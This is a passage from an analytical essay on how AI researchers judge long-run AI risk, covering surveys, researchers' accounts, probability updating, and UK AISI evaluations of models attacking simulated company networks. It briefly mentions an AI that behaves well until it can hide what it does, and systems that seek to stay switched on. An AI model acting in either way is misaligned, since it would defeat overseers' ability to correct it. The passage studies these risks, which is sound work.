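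A person can agree with the statements in both the first and last rows, although they seem to conflict, because a catastrophe need not involve AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them must have agreed with both statements, since 42% and 77% add up to 119%. The 77% is weak evidence of attention, because people can easily agree that researchers in general should be concerned about something without spending any time on it themselves.

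The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but it is based on very few people's answers. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14.

Some of Field's respondents rejected forecasting from trends. After reading a passage about AI risk, one complained that its author had extrapolated from a graph and wrote, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." Another compared the passage to the claim that computers will match the human brain once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that trend lines don't show which abilities will arrive, but they conclude that a dangerous ability could come without notice. The objection weakens confident predictions of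 danger and, equally, the view that AGI is too far away to worry about.

Many researchers also doubted that the methods of the time would lead to AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing approaches could produce it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People with this view can see scores rise every month and have no reason to think that danger is getting closer.

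### Familiarity with the arguments

Researchers may also give little thought to long-run risk because they have never come across the arguments. In Gates's interviews, 76% of interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A reader of the first transcripts objected that many AI researchers know the arguments well. Gates replied that the five recommended researchers had thought about alignment an unusual amount, but most of those chosen from conference papers had not thought much about the world 50 or more years ahead.

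Field asked about more specialised ideas, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. These figures are the ones to use, rather than the abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it.

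Researchers who knew more about AI safety concepts were somewhat more worried. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But fewer than a quarter of respondents knew it that well, so the 15% is only three or four people.

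Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers probably strengthen the correlation too, because they know the terms from their work, which they chose partly out of worry.

The same survey included a randomised experiment, which bears more directly on cause and effect. Field assigned each person one of four passages and asked for their views before and after reading it. Three warned about technology and were written by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote about near-term AGI. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Views moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage,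 or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

A conversation may do more than a short text. Five to six months after Gates's interviews, 51% of the researchers said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and people who enjoyed a friendly conversation may overstate its effect. Even at face value, these figures suggest that it is much easier to change researchers' opinions than what they work on. Gates thought that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee substantially affected how open people were, separately from how persuasive the arguments were.

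### The greatest worry and the chance of catastrophe

The largest of these surveys produced the lowest figure. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from everyone who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The researchers analysed responses from the 4,260 who finished it and confirmed their consent, or 4.3% of those invited. The published response rate of 7.6% is based on everyone who started.

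One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 written answers and assigned each up to three topics. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably irreversible, accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

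Asking people for their greatest worry cannot show how many have a particular worry. If all 100 members of a department were seriously worried about extinction, but each was slightly more worried about something else, the survey would record 0% for extinction. A researcher who worries very little about AI could still name extinction as the worst thing that comes to mind. The 3.4% is good evidence that existential risk does not dominate researchers' concerns, but it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many are worried about it.

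The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists all the topics and acknowledges that the figure is incomplete. Alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) are separate topics. Adding them to existential risk gives 10.4%, or slightly less if some answers fell under more than one topic. An answer saying that AGI was approaching before people were ready for it came under general safety, which accounts for another 1.6%.

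Half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from machines better than people at every task were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

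These results are compatible with UCL's. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In the UCL survey, too, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. The surveys measure different things, and neither shows how often respondents had thought about extinction beforehand. People who are asked for a probability have to produce one on the spot. When they are asked an open question about their worries, they name what comes to mind first, so their answers are probably closer to their everyday attention.

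Each side has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that questions about the probability of extinction assume researchers can predict it and exclude other ideas of risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to the 2023 survey, but Scientific American reports that he declined after reading the questions because he thought many took an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts replies that its response rate was 15%, compared with 4% for UCL, and that it did more to reduce nonresponse bias.

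*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* discusses an earlier AI Impacts survey with a 17% response rate. Someone asked there whether worried researchers were more likely to take part. The organiser thought any effect was probably small, because the invitations had not mentioned AGI, risk or dates, and because respondents to the 2016 survey resembled a sample of non-respondents. But people could still leave once they saw the questions, as Dietterich did, and respondents may hold different views from non-respondents with similar careers.

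Such response bias would matter much more for the AI Impacts result than for the UCL one. If people who gave extinction at least a 5% chance were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be a third instead of a half. With the same bias in the UCL survey, the true share of researchers who name existential risk first would be 1.7% instead of 3.4%. If those researchers were half as likely to respond, the true share would be 6.6%, which is still small.

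All these answers are also getting old. Tech Brew (2025) notes that the UCL researchers collected theirs before developers released reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

People's estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts imply that a deadly global AI catastrophe is about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But some forecasters gave lower estimates of the risk partly because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

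### Researchers close to the fastest progress

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about how AI might come to automate AI research, what could prevent it, and what the risks were. Seven worked at leading AI companies, where staff see new models earlier than anyone else, and four had done so in the past. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

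That 80% does not describe AI researchers in general. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Nearly everyone had already shown an interest in the subject or knew someone who had, so the study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentage.

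Most participants at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The group more confident in steady progress also paid more attention to its dangers. Everyone interviewed at a leading company said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work, but a PhD student doubted that most AI researchers ever thought about the problem.

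A former company researcher attributed the difference to "just having first-person experience of how fast things have gone". This researcher said that people inside the companies remember what models were like two and four years earlier, and the sceptical arguments of the time that turned out to be false. A researcher still at a company was calmer, and thought that others imagined self-improvement as something that would suddenly start working one day, whereas "it seems much more gradual". This researcher still paid attention to risk, and praised the company's leaders for talking openly about the dangers and encouraging staff to think about them.

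Experience is only one possible explanation for the gap between companies and universities. Participants also mentioned that strong believers leave universities for the companies, that companies depend on investors and gain from making bold claims, and that academics risk ridicule or lost funding if they raise such scenarios. Any of these could produce the same gap even if watching progress changed nobody's mind. The exact counts are also somewhat uncertain, because a single researcher identified the themes in the transcripts and the interviewers used the language model Claude to sort participants into the categories behind their charts.

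The UCL data allow a rough check on whether working in industry itself affects attention to existential risk. Karanam reports that about the same share of respondents named it in universities and industry. But industry includes many firms that only apply AI, so this is weak evidence about the few companies that build the most capable models.

People outside AI companies may also see fewer of the incremental advances in future. Among the 20 participants who clearly answered the question, half expected AI companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, university researchers will judge the pace of progress from models well behind the best, and the next frontier model they see may be a larger jump in capability.

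### Support for slowing down

By 2026 many researchers wanted to slow AI development or at least have the option. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports an autumn survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The result concerns policy, and people can support a slowdown because they worry about jobs or misinformation as well as catastrophe. Field had earlier asked when people should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible", but the two surveys differ too much in wording and participants to show a trend.

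In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement warns that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatures show that many employees are concerned, but not what share of staff agree, because people may decline to sign for many reasons. One signer, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI she kept finding herself "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances", however often she updated her predictions. Repeatedly seeing progress seems to have increased her concern.

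### How to test the effect of small gains

None of these studies tests whether experiencing incremental progress changes how much attention researchers pay to long-run risk. Field's experiment varied which arguments people read, and Gates followed up with people after a conversation. The 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues include researchers' own explanations, but these conflicted, and nobody measured the researchers' views before they joined a company.

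A proper test would give people the same information about progress but vary how they receive it. It could run as follows:

1. Recruit machine learning students and engineers. Ask how they would divide ten paid hours between improving a model and studying long-run risk.
2. Show everyone the same results from a series of models over six months. A randomly chosen half sees them week by week, one small gain at a time, and the other half sees the whole series at the end.
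3. Ask everyone to predict what the next models will be able to do.
4. Offer the ten hours again, this time as real work, and record what people choose.

If frequent small gains dull attention, the weekly group should spend less time on long-run risk, even though both groups have seen the same results. The predictions would help explain any difference, since the weekly group might expect less progress, or might expect just as much but have grown used to it.

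The study would need to be fairly large. If 30% of one group and 20% of the other spend most of their hours on long-run risk, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the 15% response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, this would take about 3,900 invitations, a fifth of the number sent for that survey.

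Viewing weekly charts for six months is a poor substitute for spending years in a laboratory, where people also have colleagues, salaries and deadlines that depend on the next gain. A second study could therefore follow people with job offers from leading AI companies from before they decide, and compare those who accept with those who go elsewhere. The two groups could still differ in other ways, but repeated measurements would show whether the people who joined were already more worried or became so after watching a few models improve.

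## How working with small gains can change a researcher's view of risk

Without such studies, the best evidence of how small gains affect researchers' thinking is their own accounts. These can show how someone who has watched years of steady improvement becomes calm or alarmed, but not how many people reason that way. The people who give interviews and write essays are mostly famous, and some run companies that profit from high expectations of AI.

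### Reasons for calm in daily work

In early 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, explained in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. He compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. It might be serious in hundreds of years, once people have settled there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison in March 2016, the same week that AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

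Ng thought the danger was so distant that he could not see how to work on it. Much of a researcher's job is choosing the next experiment, and a catastrophe centuries away doesn't suggest one. But people can still do something today about a distant problem. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that if astronomers saw an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it at once. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who sees nothing useful to do should spend two hours trying to think of something before saying so.

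Ng also reasoned from the systems he worked on. He saw no path from them to software that turns evil, and he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs had read far more text than any person could, yet still translated worse than people. This was a good reason to think they learned differently from people. But translation then improved enormously, even though models still needed far more text than people do. A weakness that looks fundamental to the people working on a system may therefore not hold it back for long.

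People who build AI spend much of their time on what doesn't work. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, says that a language model that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" when someone asks it a version of a question that its training did not cover. Yudkowsky adds that companies don't pay experts to do what a graduate student could do in a week, so their work feels hard every year, however fast the field moves. When he asked on Twitter how long ago the whole field would have struggled with something that one student could now do in a week, the most common answer was five years.

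Progress can be hard to notice when a system's use grows as its failure rate falls. Suppose a system fails on 40% of requests, its failure rate halves every year, and the number of requests doubles every year. The engineer who handles the failures sees 400 a day out of 1,000 requests in the first year, 400 out of 2,000 in the second and 400 out of 4,000 in the third. The failure rate has dropped to 10% by then, but the engineer's daily workload hasn't changed.

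Gains also stop feeling remarkable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that "we get used to stuff fast". Someone may have expected to be frightened by an AI that could plan or pass a coding interview. When it arrives, their surroundings are as ordinary as before, and they feel that this can't be the frightening thing they had in mind.

Some of this discounting is sensible. Yudkowsky points out that the impressive tasks AI manages first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about chess than about progress towards general intelligence. But this explanation becomes less convincing each time someone uses it, and a person who applies it to chess, Go, translation and programming in turn is no longer treating any achievement as evidence.

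Research careers also reward quick results. LeCun says that a good idea may take twenty years to affect a product and that scientists "have to score something sooner", by presenting papers and earning citations. He was arguing that companies should let their researchers publish, not discussing risk, but the same incentives favour work that produces results this year. Yudkowsky saw a similar tendency to postpone when MIRI was short of money. People who planned to donate "next year" often put it off for another year when the time came.

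Each of these mechanisms is plausible, but the evidence for each comes from only a few people. Ng and LeCun would also reject the idea that their jobs had made them less attentive to risk. They gave reasons for thinking the danger remote or manageable, and we can't tell from their accounts alone how much daily experience made those reasons persuasive.

### Fixing problems as they appear

LeCun has the most developed argument that gradual progress makes AI safer. In a March 2024 podcast interview with Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he says that superintelligence is "not going to be an event". He expects people to build systems about as smart as a cat first, then make them smarter step by step, adding guardrails and correcting them when they fail. He also expects that if somebody's AI goes rogue, other people's AI systems will help stop it.

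He takes the jet engine as his model. Engineers had no general theory of engine safety and spent decades adjusting engines until they were reliable enough to carry people halfway round the world. He says manufacturers have no separate group for turbojet safety, because improving an engine also makes it safer.

Amodei also compares AI to aircraft, but draws a different lesson. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that powerful models, like planes, should have to pass outside tests, and that a government agency should be able to block their release. Both men are partly right about the history, because aviation became safe through both repeated repair and strict certification.

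Repair works when failures are visible and people survive them. If an engine breaks on a test stand, its makers can take it apart to find out why. LeCun's argument is therefore strong for the ordinary faults that developers fix every week, but weaker for the case Yudkowsky raised in 2021, in which an AI behaves well until it can hide everything it does. Years of successful repairs would give developers confidence, even though none of those repairs would have tested that kind of failure.

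### Steady gains as a reason to expect more

Amodei watched the same kind of progress and became convinced that AI would soon surpass people. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, he says that when he first saw the effects of scaling in 2019, he gave it perhaps a 50% chance of leading to extremely capable AI. He now gives a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that AI's abilities have risen smoothly while the public has swung between excitement and disappointment. He says he can "feel the pace of progress, and the clock ticking down" from having watched that rise inside Anthropic.

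Amodei thinks the difference lies in what people look at. He recalls that those following the curve expected AI to reshape society within a few years, while "those looking only at what AI could do at the time" saw something closer to a new consumer app. This explains part of the disagreement. The engineer with 400 failures a day would reach a different view by looking at a chart of the failure rate.

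LeCun knows the charts too, but his research experience was different. He had spent at least ten years trying to get networks to understand the world by predicting video. He says he was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text, and that video turned out to be much harder. Amodei was at OpenAI while it developed GPT-2. He told Patel about giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough statistical regression that nobody had taught it. LeCun had worked for years on a problem where prediction worked poorly, while Amodei had worked on one where it kept succeeding, so it isn't surprising that they expect different things from more of it.

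They disagree mainly about what is still missing. Amodei has believed since 2017 that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, broad data, long training and a goal that can keep driving improvement. LeCun thinks human-level AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs first. If he is right, steady gains can continue for years without leading to it.

Even the heads of two leading AI companies differ on this. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum, Amodei said he found it very hard to see how AI at the level of a Nobel laureate could take longer than a few years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also speaking there, kept to his estimate of a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought one or two ingredients might be missing, such as the ability to come up with a good scientific question.

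Amodei's account also has weaknesses. He says that AI gets predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill with more compute and training, but scaling experiments don't support so strong a claim. Lourie and colleagues found smooth improvement on fewer than half of the tasks they examined. Amodei says the overall pace has been roughly what he expected, but that he might not have predicted how far models would advance in programming. He is also judging his own past expectations, and his company benefits if investors share his current view of AI progress.

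A researcher can also expect rapid progress without expecting disaster. Amodei writes that more than a decade of dealing with the messiness of real systems has made him sceptical of the theoretical argument that instrumental convergence will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. This reasoning is close to what Steinhardt calls the engineering approach. But the same messiness also worries him, because models have developed many strange behaviours that nobody intended, and a very capable model might develop a destructive one.

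### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He changed his mind partly because of what the new models could do. Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a test of understanding.

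He also had a theoretical reason. Large language models seemed to hold far more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, so he began to think that their learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. Many copies of a model can also learn from different data and share what they learn by combining their weights. Ng had concluded in 2015 that the brain's algorithm was better, based on how much text a machine needed rather than how many connections it had.

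Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That July he told a US Senate committee that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He also wrote that summer about how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they believed in might do great harm. That difficulty would be another reason for inattention, and it has little to do with whether progress comes in small steps.

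Hinton and Bengio have kept warning about the risks. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and, according to the World Economic Forum, talked at length about AI's dangers at Davos in January 2026. LeCun, who shared their prize and saw the same models, did not join them. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he had a "dim view of the current state of AI" but was optimistic about its future.

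Hinton and Bengio had watched neural networks improve for decades before they became alarmed. Gradual progress may have made them slow to see the risk. But AI had also advanced faster than they expected, which was a good reason to change their minds. Their accounts fit either explanation, and two cases cannot show how many other researchers changed their minds.

### Why there may be no agreed alarm

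Many researchers who saw no urgent danger assumed that a clear sign would come in time. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event before AGI itself would be one. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did not report it.

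Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But people leave the building when an alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like the alarm, because experts will always be able to dispute what a particular advance means.

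He thought leading researchers would believe AGI was close only when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when AI seemed smart in conversation. He expected the last sign to appear only with AGI itself. ChatGPT arguably showed it in 2022, and experts disagreed about what it meant, as he had predicted. But most people did not regard ChatGPT as AGI, so the sign came earlier than he expected. Worry about AI also became respectable without a warning sign that everyone accepted, and by 2026 many researchers supported a slowdown.

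Yudkowsky cites two examples to show that even the people building a technology can't tell when success is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

The Wright story comes from a 1908 speech in France, in which Wilbur described his own mistake. He made the prediction after a discouraging season of glider tests. That autumn the brothers began measuring wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and the results helped them design a much better machine. His prediction was based on what he knew at the time, and a few months of experiments made it out of date.

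The Fermi story is less clear. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi doubted that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons, which nobody had yet measured. Within weeks he and Szilard were running experiments that suggested it would. He guessed wrong about a fact of nature, which is different from misjudging how close his own project was to success. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying a year later that useful nuclear power was fifty years away, but he admits he lost the source.

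Both examples were chosen with hindsight, from technologies that arrived soon after someone doubted them. A fair sample would cover every builder who said "fifty years", including those who were right. LeCun complains of the opposite error, saying that people had claimed for 12 to 15 years that AGI was just around the corner and had been "systematically wrong".

Yudkowsky accepts that some builders who thought success was far away were right. He claims only that success feels far away to builders whether or not it is. Testing this would require knowing how often builders feel that way when success is far away and how often they do when it is near. If 90% do when success is decades away and 80% still do two years beforehand, the feeling is very weak evidence that success is far away. If only 10% do two years beforehand, it is strong evidence. Two anecdotes show little more than that some builders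 feel this way shortly before they succeed.

A reader of the essay pointed out that a good forecaster can look just as foolish. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the one comes up. If breakthroughs arrive this way, Wilbur's mistake was partly bad luck.

Yudkowsky has better evidence from a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was 50% to 60%, and it reached about 70% within months. The Winograd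 forecast still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but the panellists' hesitation suggests that their confidence about the distant future was not based on a clear idea of what AI could do in the next two years.

### Worrying before the evidence is vivid

Carlsmith asks what people should do if they already expect the next few models to frighten them. He had followed AI closely and expected language models to improve fast, but part of him was still surprised when he used the new ones. He thinks this reaction was a mistake because he had already predicted the improvement.

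The rule behind his argument is that your probability for an event today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each one. If D is a catastrophe and E is some future evidence,

P(D) = P(E)·P(D | E) + P(not E)·P(D | not E)

In Carlsmith's example, you think there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". You would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Someone who says 10% today, but knows they would say 50% on meeting such a model, is inconsistent.

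The rule allows you to predict which way your view will probably move. In this example, there is an 80% chance that it will rise from 42% to 50% and a 20% chance that it will fall much further, to 10%. The rule also limits the chance that you will become much more worried. If your probability is p and there is a chance q that it will later be x times as high, those cases alone contribute q·x·p to the average. This can't exceed p, so q can be at most 1/x. For example, someone at 1% should see no more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

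In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These estimates implied that if such AI existed, he would think a catastrophe only about 8% likely (5 divided by 65). He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should expect to worry a little more as it gets closer. Similarly, suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%.

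The same reasoning shows how small gains can add up. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress will continue on trend, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it does and zero if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 10%. Suppose also that each new model is certain to be on trend if progress is going to continue, and has a 70% chance of being on trend if it isn't. After five models in a row on trend, the researcher should put the chance that progress will continue at 86% and the risk at 17%. Each model raises the risk estimate by less than two percentage points, so a researcher who ignored changes that small would still estimate it at 10%.

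The rule assumes that your later self will judge the evidence well. Carlsmith gives the example of a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, which is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. He generally trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, and he says this should apply whether that self is calmer or more afraid. But if people get used to things as quickly as he says, some of that later calm will come from familiarity and deserves no more trust than the flyer's fear.

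People also don't carry a complete set of probabilities in their heads. Their estimates vary from day to day, and very small ones are especially unreliable, since someone estimating the probability of an absurd event may change the number a billionfold a moment later. Carlsmith therefore warns against keeping a low estimate just to stay consistent with an earlier one, because the earlier one may have been wrong.

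Researchers can still use the rule without such precision. Before the next model is ready, they can write down a few things it might be able to do and how much each would worry them. When the model arrives, they can compare their reaction with what they wrote, before the model seems normal.

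## Dangerous capabilities and whether they were seen coming

Several institutions have also published forecasts of dangerous capabilities, or trends that imply them, and then tested new models as they arrived. The fullest record is on cyberattacks, where one government body has run comparable tests for three years.

### A small network in April 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models two kinds of hacking test. In narrow tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which the model has to plan an attack, link many steps and recover from mistakes.

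Progress on the narrow tasks looked gradual. AISI reports that in 2023 models began completing apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience, and in 2025 they began completing expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years or more.

The first range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Counting steps would therefore have shown before April that models could get halfway through the attack, even though none had finished it.

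The network was an easy target. AISI had deliberately left a route through it, and the model started with access to it. There were no defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control technology.

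A later version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so anyone who expected capabilities to change only when a new model launched would have missed the improvement.

### The institute's own trend

AISI had been tracking a trend in its narrow tasks by measuring each model's time horizon at 80% reliability. It capped each task at 2.5 million tokens so that results from different years would be comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

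In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. At those two rates, the horizon would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 to roughly 27 and 40 minutes, respectively, six months later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take experts more than eight hours.

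AISI had described its curve as "not a future prediction", so it would be unfair to call it a failed forecast. But a planner who wanted a date would have had little else to use. The February estimate also looked solid by the usual check, in which leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check shows whether a trend depends on a single past result, but it gives very little evidence about whether the next model will follow the trend.

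After April, the narrow tasks were close to useless for measuring the best models. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

### The hardest network in December 2026

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

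| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models received a goal and no other help. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

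- AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials.
- The software lacked the security updates issued since September 2026.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

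The last condition could make an attack easier or harder, because a small network also offers fewer ways in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models had no internet access and that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). According to Thesis9, AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them.

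Even a correct trend would not have given a date for Zero Energy. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of tasks AI could complete would have grown about threefold between April and December. But AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones and cannot quantify the difference, so nobody could have placed Zero Energy on the trend line.

The change from no successes to only successes also exaggerates the difference between the models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. These are big gains for one generation,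 but GPT-5.6 Sol clearly had much of the ability already. AISI thinks it might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A forecaster could have predicted from earlier results on other tests that the next model would probably be better at hacking, but it is much less clear that anyone could have predicted it would get through this particular network every time.

### Official forecasts and real attacks

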